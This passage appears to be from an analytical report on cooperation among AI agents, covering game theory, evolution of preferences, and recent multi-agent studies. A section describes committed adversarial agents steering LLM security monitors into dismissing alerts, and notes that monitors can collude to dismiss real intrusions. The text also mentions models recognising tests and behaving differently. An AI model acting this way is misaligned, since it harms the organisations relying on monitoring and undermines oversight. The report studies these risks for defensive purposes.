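Tit-for-tat handles mistakes badly. Suppose two tit-for-tat players each make the wrong move with a small probability in every round. At any time they are both cooperating, taking turns defecting, or both defecting. One mistake is enough to turn mutual cooperation or mutual defection into turn-taking. While they take turns, a mistake by the player who was about to defect restores cooperation, and a mistake by the player who was about to cooperate starts mutual defection. These two mistakes are equally likely, so over a long game the players spend a quarter of the rounds cooperating, half taking turns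 and a quarter defecting. Their average payoff is

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

The players would earn the same on average if they chose each move by tossing a coin. Making mistakes rarer postpones the first breakdown but doesn't raise the long-run average payoff. If each player errs in 1 per cent of moves, the first breakdown comes after about 50 rounds.

### How much an agent can forgive

An agent can end the cycle by sometimes cooperating after a defection. Let *f* be the probability that it does so. A counterpart might try to exploit this forgiveness in two ways:

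- **Defect every time.** The counterpart earns 5 points when the agent forgives and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 1 + 4*f*. This exceeds the 3 points from steady cooperation if *f* is above 1/2.
- **Defect once, then return to cooperating.** The counterpart earns 5 points and then an average of 3*f*, compared with 6 for cooperating twice. This pays if *f* is above 1/3.

An agent can therefore forgive at most one defection in three without giving its counterpart a reason to defect. Nowak and Sigmund arrived at the same figure in 1992, according to *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996), a review of research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists call this strategy generous tit-for-tat. If 1 per cent of moves are mistakes, two players who use it average about 2.97 points a round.

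The limit of one in three applies to very long games. If the game continues with probability δ after each round, the limit is

*f* ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ)

This is about one in four when δ is 0.9 and one in six when δ is 0.8, the probability CoopEval uses. When δ is 2/3, the agent can't safely forgive at all.

Forgiving one defection in three deters only counterparts that want more points. Against a constant defector, an agent that forgives at this rate earns an average of 6 points over ten rounds, while tit-for-tat earns 9 and constant defection earns 10. A designer who expects sabotage as well as selfishness may want the agent to stop forgiving after several defections in a row.

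### Generosity that lets defectors in

Unlimited forgiveness looks harmless as long as nobody defects. Suppose a population plays ten-round games without mistakes, and a share *u* are unconditional cooperators while the rest play tit-for-tat. Everyone cooperates in every round and earns 30 points a game. Now add one constant defector. It earns 50 points against an unconditional cooperator and 14 against a tit-for-tat player, for an average of

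50*u* + 14(1 − *u*) = 14 + 36*u*

This is more than 30 if *u* exceeds 4/9. The defector earns more than the agents around it above that share and less below it. Among AI agents, a profitable strategy can spread because users switch to it or developers copy it.

A marketplace operator can't tell from ordinary trade which side of the threshold the population is on, because the cooperation rate is 100 per cent on both sides. Longer games help only a little, because the threshold in a game of *n* rounds is (*n* − 2)/(2(*n* − 1)), which is 3/8 for five rounds and approaches 1/2 as *n* grows.

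Unconditional cooperators earn as much as tit-for-tat players, so nothing in this population keeps their share low. Mistakes even give them an advantage. In a long game with mistakes in 1 per cent of moves, an unconditional cooperator earns about 2.96 points a round against tit-for-tat players, who earn only 2.25 against one another. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* describes how tit-for-tat can invade a population of defectors, how unconditional cooperators then replace tit-for-tat because they avoid its long feuds, and how defectors quickly undermine the unconditional cooperators. *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) found that populations of these three strategies cycle.

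The defectors' success can also be temporary. Unconditional cooperators disappear first because they lose more to defectors than tit-for-tat players do. Tit-for-tat then earns more than constant defection, unless tit-for-tat players have become very rare. A marketplace might recover by itself, but many owners would lose money in the meantime.

Choosing a better strategy doesn't entirely remove the problem. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a proof that no strategy in the ordinary repeated game can resist every indirect invasion, in which one strategy spreads unnoticed and makes room for another. Some strategies do resist invasions that begin with unconditional cooperators. One is Pavlov, which repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 points and switches after earning 1 or 0. If it mistakenly defects against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 5 and keeps defecting,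 which stops unconditional cooperators from spreading. In simulations by Nowak and Sigmund that Brembs describes, Pavlov ended up dominant more than 80 per cent of the time.

The agents that Piche and colleagues trained with Advantage Alignment also exploited unconditional cooperators. This hurts the cooperators' owners, but in a large population it might help keep out agents that always defect.

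### If cooperation is concern for others

A stable concern for others should persist when the wording changes or the agent becomes more capable, but it may not survive competition, because agents that care about others can earn lower payoffs than agents that don't. Economists study this problem with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari pioneered in 1992. In models of this kind, an agent's preferences determine its choices, but only its material payoff determines whether agents of its kind become more common.

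The result depends heavily on whether agents can observe one another's preferences. Suppose the agents in a population play one-round prisoner's dilemmas with random partners. A share *x* of them are inequity-averse, with envy and guilt weights of 3/5, and the rest are selfish. The inequity-averse agents cooperate only if the chance that their partner will cooperate is above 80 per cent.

If all agents can see each other's preferences, inequity-averse agents can cooperate with one another and defect against selfish agents. They earn an average of 1 + 2*x*, while selfish agents earn 1. The inequity-averse agents therefore become more common, however few there are at first.

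If preferences are hidden, inequity-averse agents have to treat all partners alike. When *x* is above 80 per cent, they can cooperate with everyone, which earns them 3*x*. Selfish agents earn 1 + 4*x*, so they become more common until *x* falls to 80 per cent. The inequity-averse agents, who are still most of the population, then stop cooperating, and everybody earns 1.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya proved a more general version of this result in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). When agents can't observe one another's preferences, the only stable outcomes are Nash equilibria of the game in material payoffs. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

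Visible preferences don't help every kind of prosocial agent. An altruist that values its partner's points at 3/4 of its own cooperates even with a partner it knows to be selfish. Altruists therefore earn 3*x* and selfish agents 1 + 4*x* whether or not anyone can observe preferences. So a developer that wants a prosocial model to survive competition would do better with inequity aversion than with altruism, if others can verify that the model has this preference.

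AI agents could be easier to verify than people, which would help fair agents find one another. A marketplace could certify which model an agent runs on, and anyone can study a model with public weights. But an owner's private instructions can change how the model behaves, and attackers with access to the model can practise against it, as Qwen did against GPT-OSS-120B.

An agent's claim to be fair is weak evidence, because a selfish agent can make the same claim. Suppose half the population is inequity-averse and carries a certificate of fairness. If more than a quarter of the selfish agents also obtain the certificate, fewer than 80 per cent of its holders are fair, and the inequity-averse agents stop trusting it. Below that threshold, a selfish agent averages 3 points a game with a certificate and 1 without, so its owner has a strong incentive to forge one.

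Dekel and colleagues found that even a rare signal can destabilize an equilibrium if it fully reveals an opponent's preferences. In the example above, if preferences become visible in a share *s* of games and everyone defects in the others, inequity-averse agents earn 1 + 2*xs*, which is still more than selfish agents earn. By contrast, *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) showed that an almost uninformative signal leaves every strict Nash equilibrium stable, no matter how often agents receive it. Occasional thorough audits may therefore support cooperation better than a constant exchange of unverified claims.

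### If cooperation is a response to wording

Cooperation that depends on wording can disappear when an operator renames an action or a user writes a different prompt. Many agents may then stop cooperating at once, because agents that run on the same model tend to react to the same words in the same way.

Suppose a project needs contributions from at least 50 of 100 agents, and the average contribution rate is 60 per cent. If each agent decides independently, the project succeeds about 98 per cent of the time. Now suppose that all the agents contribute for the same 60 per cent of possible project descriptions and refuse for the rest. Either everyone contributes or nobody does, so the project fails 40 per cent of the time. A test that measured only the average rate would miss this difference. Running agents on several models would reduce the risk, as long as those models don't all react to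 the same words.

Users' instructions can have an even larger effect than labels. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for repeated group games. They requested either a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", or a selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic" and "self-interested". Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program. The table shows how often the programs contributed to a public good, averaged over every possible history of the other players' moves in a short game.

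| Model | Collective attitude, % | Selfish attitude, % |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39 | 14 |

Synonyms led to similar strategies with one exception, the word "collective" in a game with a shared resource. The models therefore seem to respond to the instruction's meaning and not only to particular words. But a user's request for selfish play mostly overrides any prosociality they gained in training.

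The format of a prompt can also determine whether aggressive strategies outscore cooperative ones. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, had GPT-4o write strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds with the payoffs used in this report's examples. When the experimenters made a plain request, aggressive strategies averaged 1.81 points a round against one another, while cooperative strategies averaged 1.55 against them. A user surrounded by aggressive agents would therefore choose aggression too. If every agent is either aggressive or cooperative, this happens once about 78 per cent are aggressive.

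The trap disappeared when the experimenters asked GPT-4o to criticize and rewrite its strategy. Cooperative strategies then averaged 2.53 points against aggressive ones, more than the 2.20 that aggressive strategies earned against one another. The rewritten aggressive strategies cooperated more often, so they did less damage, but also performed better than before and might attract more users.

### When users copy whoever earns more

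Users choose between models as well as between instructions, and they may choose whatever seems to work for others. In their 2026 study, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who did this. Each user had one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. Their agents met in random groups of 4 or 64, played for 20 rounds, and saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round. Each user then looked at one other user and might copy that user's model and attitude. The probability of copying was

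1 / [1 + exp(−(other user's payoff − own payoff))]

with payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. A user copied an equally successful peer half the time, the most successful possible peer at most 73 per cent of the time, and a much less successful one at least 27 per cent of the time. Success therefore had only a modest influence on each decision, but the simulation repeated this step for 2,000 generations.

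The agents played a public goods game, a common-pool resource game and a collective-risk game. In the collective-risk game, each player either keeps 1 point or contributes it, and everyone receives 2 points if at least half the group contributes. The table shows averages over the final 100 generations. Welfare is 0 at the lowest possible total payoff and 100 at the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 (%) | Welfare | Collective users, groups of 64 (%) | Welfare |
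|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40 | 65 | 11 | 4 |
| Collective risk | 18 | 57 | 9 | 23 |
| Common-pool resource | 56 | 91 | 19 | 15 |

Selfish attitudes took over in all three games when the groups had 64 members. In the public goods game, a welfare score of 4 means that agents contributed only 4 per cent of the time. The score of 23 in the collective-risk game is slightly below the 24 that large groups would score if nobody contributed, because some agents still gave up points without reaching the threshold.

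Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups did better because some happened to contain only cooperative agents, whose high earnings attracted imitators. If 40 per cent of users ask for collective play, an agent in a group of four has three collective partners 6.4 per cent of the time. An agent in a group of 64 practically never has 63 collective partners.

An agent also loses more by contributing to the public good in a large group. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally, so for each point contributed, the contributor gets back half a point in a group of four and about 0.03 points in a group of 64. The experiment changes group size and the contributor's loss together, so it doesn't show how much of the collapse in that game is due to each.

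In the collective-risk game, as in the prisoner's dilemma, excess cooperation made defection profitable. A group of four earns 10 points in total if two members contribute but only 8 if all four do. Agents using the collective strategies often contributed more than necessary, so a selfish agent could withhold its point and the group would still reach the threshold. The selfish agent would earn 3 points while the others earned 2, which would give users a reason to copy it.

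The simulation shows the direction in which imitation pushes a population, but it doesn't predict how quickly a real market would move, since real users may stay with a familiar brand or avoid the trouble of switching. The results also depended on how strongly users responded to payoffs, although larger groups remained riskier. All three models were among their developers' smaller ones and ran at low reasoning effort. Within these limits, the study gives a good reason not to rely on a prosocial default where large anonymous groups share a resource and users can easily replace or reinstruct their agents.

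### Adversaries that don't care what they earn

Market competition removes agents that earn too little, but an attacker may be willing to lose points. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, tested such committed adversaries in groups of 12 agents that monitored security alerts. The agents, all copies of Llama-3.1-8B, met in random pairs and chose whether to escalate an alert to a human or dismiss it. According to the prompt, an agent gained 100 points for matching its partner's choice and lost 50 for differing. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. The adversaries always dismissed the alert.

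An adversary can influence agents it never meets. Suppose four of the 12 agents are adversaries and the honest agents dismiss alerts 65 per cent of the time. A randomly chosen partner then dismisses the alert with probability

(8 × 0.65 + 4)/12 = 0.77

Honest agents that remember more dismissals also dismiss more alerts, and other agents then remember those dismissals. Magistrali and Shani measured this response in groups without adversaries and calculated the rate at which the feedback should settle.

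| Adversaries among 12 agents | Forecast dismissal rate, % | Measured rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9 | 60.6 |
| 4 | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 68.0 | 68.5 |

The forecasts are close, but the test was fairly easy, because a constant forecast of 65 per cent would also have stayed within the allowed 5-point error. Still, the method used only records from normal operation, so an operator could estimate a group's vulnerability before an attack.

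Testing agents one at a time was less informative. Two of the alerts differed only in whether a missing log record had arrived. A single agent's dismissal rates for these two alerts differed by about 4 percentage points. In groups whose members couldn't see one another's reasons, the rates differed by 28 points in the opposite direction.

The damage was mostly reversible. After the researchers replaced six adversaries with honest agents, the average dismissal rate returned close to its original level, whether the attack had lasted five rounds or thirty. Recovery was less steady when they removed the adversaries without replacing them. In all four of those runs, the share of remaining agents dismissing the alert later rose back to at least three-quarters.

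Letting honest agents see one another's reasons gave mixed results. For one alert, three adversaries who argued their case raised dismissals by 21 points when the honest agents' reasons were hidden, but not when they were visible. For the other, visible reasons weakened the attack but made agents dismiss the alert more often even when there was no attack. Groups that saw real explanations reached the three-quarters mark an average of 39 rounds earlier than groups that saw random words of the same length.

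This was a coordination game, in which both partners gained by agreeing, so the results don't directly measure how adversaries affect cooperation in a social dilemma. They do show that a few agents that never adjust can steer agents that adjust to others. Conditional cooperators also adjust to others, and they retaliate against selfish partners. Retaliation protects them, but a saboteur could deliberately provoke it to break up a cooperative group, much as one uncooperative agent ruined the outcome for the others in GovSim.

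### Cooperation that harms outsiders

The monitors in this experiment earned points by agreeing with each other, whether or not the alert was real. If two monitors agree to dismiss a genuine intrusion, they have cooperated, but the company they work for suffers. Cooperation rates don't include this harm because they measure only what players do for one another.

Price-fixing is an example. Suppose two sellers play the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating means keeping a high price and defecting means undercutting it. The sellers earn 4 points more in total if they both keep prices high than if they undercut each other. Their customers pay for that gain and also lose the benefit of anything they no longer buy at the higher price, so they are better off if the sellers defect.

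Almost everything that makes cooperation robust would also help a cartel. Repeated meetings let sellers punish a rival that cuts its price, forgiveness keeps one mistaken price from starting a price war, and a public record lets new partners see who has defected before. Willis, Du and Leibo make the related point that social skills can serve antisocial purposes. A marketplace operator may therefore want to support cooperation between buyers and sellers while making it harder for competing sellers to coordinate.

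Concern for others prevents this harm only if it includes people outside the game. Suppose an altruist values its partner's points at 3/4 of its own and knows that the partner will keep the high price. If the altruist also keeps the high price, it loses 2 points and its partner gains 3, which the altruist values at 2.25, so it joins the cartel. If customers would also lose 4 points, the altruist refuses if it values each of their points at more than 1/16 of its own. A small concern for customers would be enough here, but training an agent to be fair to its negotiating partner might not provide any.

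The games in *COOPSHIFT*, CoopEval and GovSim give payoffs only to the players, so a high cooperation rate doesn't show what an agent would do if cooperating hurt someone outside the game. Experimenters could test this by adding a passive third party, telling the players how each choice affects it, and measuring whether they still cooperate as the harm grows.

### What simple games can tell a designer

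Even a better set of games might say little about deployed agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that toy experiments with current language models can't provide robust evidence about advanced agents in real settings. It gives four reasons:

- The games are much simpler than real situations, but complex simulations make it hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.
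- Models react to irrelevant details of the description, and they have probably read about the classic games in training.
- Current models are not very strategic, so they may cooperate because they fail to pursue a goal competently. Evaluators could mistake this for safety.
- Models may recognize that they are in a test and behave differently.

The concern about incompetence applies to cooperation that comes from noise. A developer might call a weak model safe because it cooperates, then find that a stronger successor defects. Varying the payoffs and labels helps detect both cooperation from noise and reactions to wording. It doesn't solve the problem of test awareness, because a prompt with a payoff table looks like a test whatever the actions are called.

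Willis and colleagues (2026) defend simple games as a way to isolate strategic reasoning from the difficulty of operating in a complex environment. Simple games also allow much more complete testing. In a seven-round game with three other players, an agent can face only 5,461 different histories of how many others cooperated, so the experimenters could run every strategy on all of them. Because each strategy was a readable program, a developer could also inspect it before deployment. This defence is weaker for an agent that makes each decision afresh after reading emails, contracts and web pages than for one that commits to a fixed program.

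Failures in simple games are often more informative than successes. If an agent accepts that scissors beat rock, its developer has good reason to worry about more complicated lies, but an agent that rejects this claim may still believe a false delivery date. A failure may not recur in exactly the same way in deployment, where the agent could have better tools or more time to reason, but the developer can use it to decide what to test next.

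The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes studying the properties that produce cooperation instead of scoring cooperation itself. These properties include altruism, a dislike of others doing better, the ability to judge who is trustworthy, and exploitability. Researchers would measure each property across many different tasks and separately study how it affects groups of agents. The foundation acknowledges that researchers might define a property badly or overlook an important one, so it would still use simulated games to test predictions. If separate tests suggest that an agent is inequity-averse, for example, it should cooperate with partners it can verify as cooperators and stop when they defect. A simulated market with both cooperators and defectors could show whether it does.
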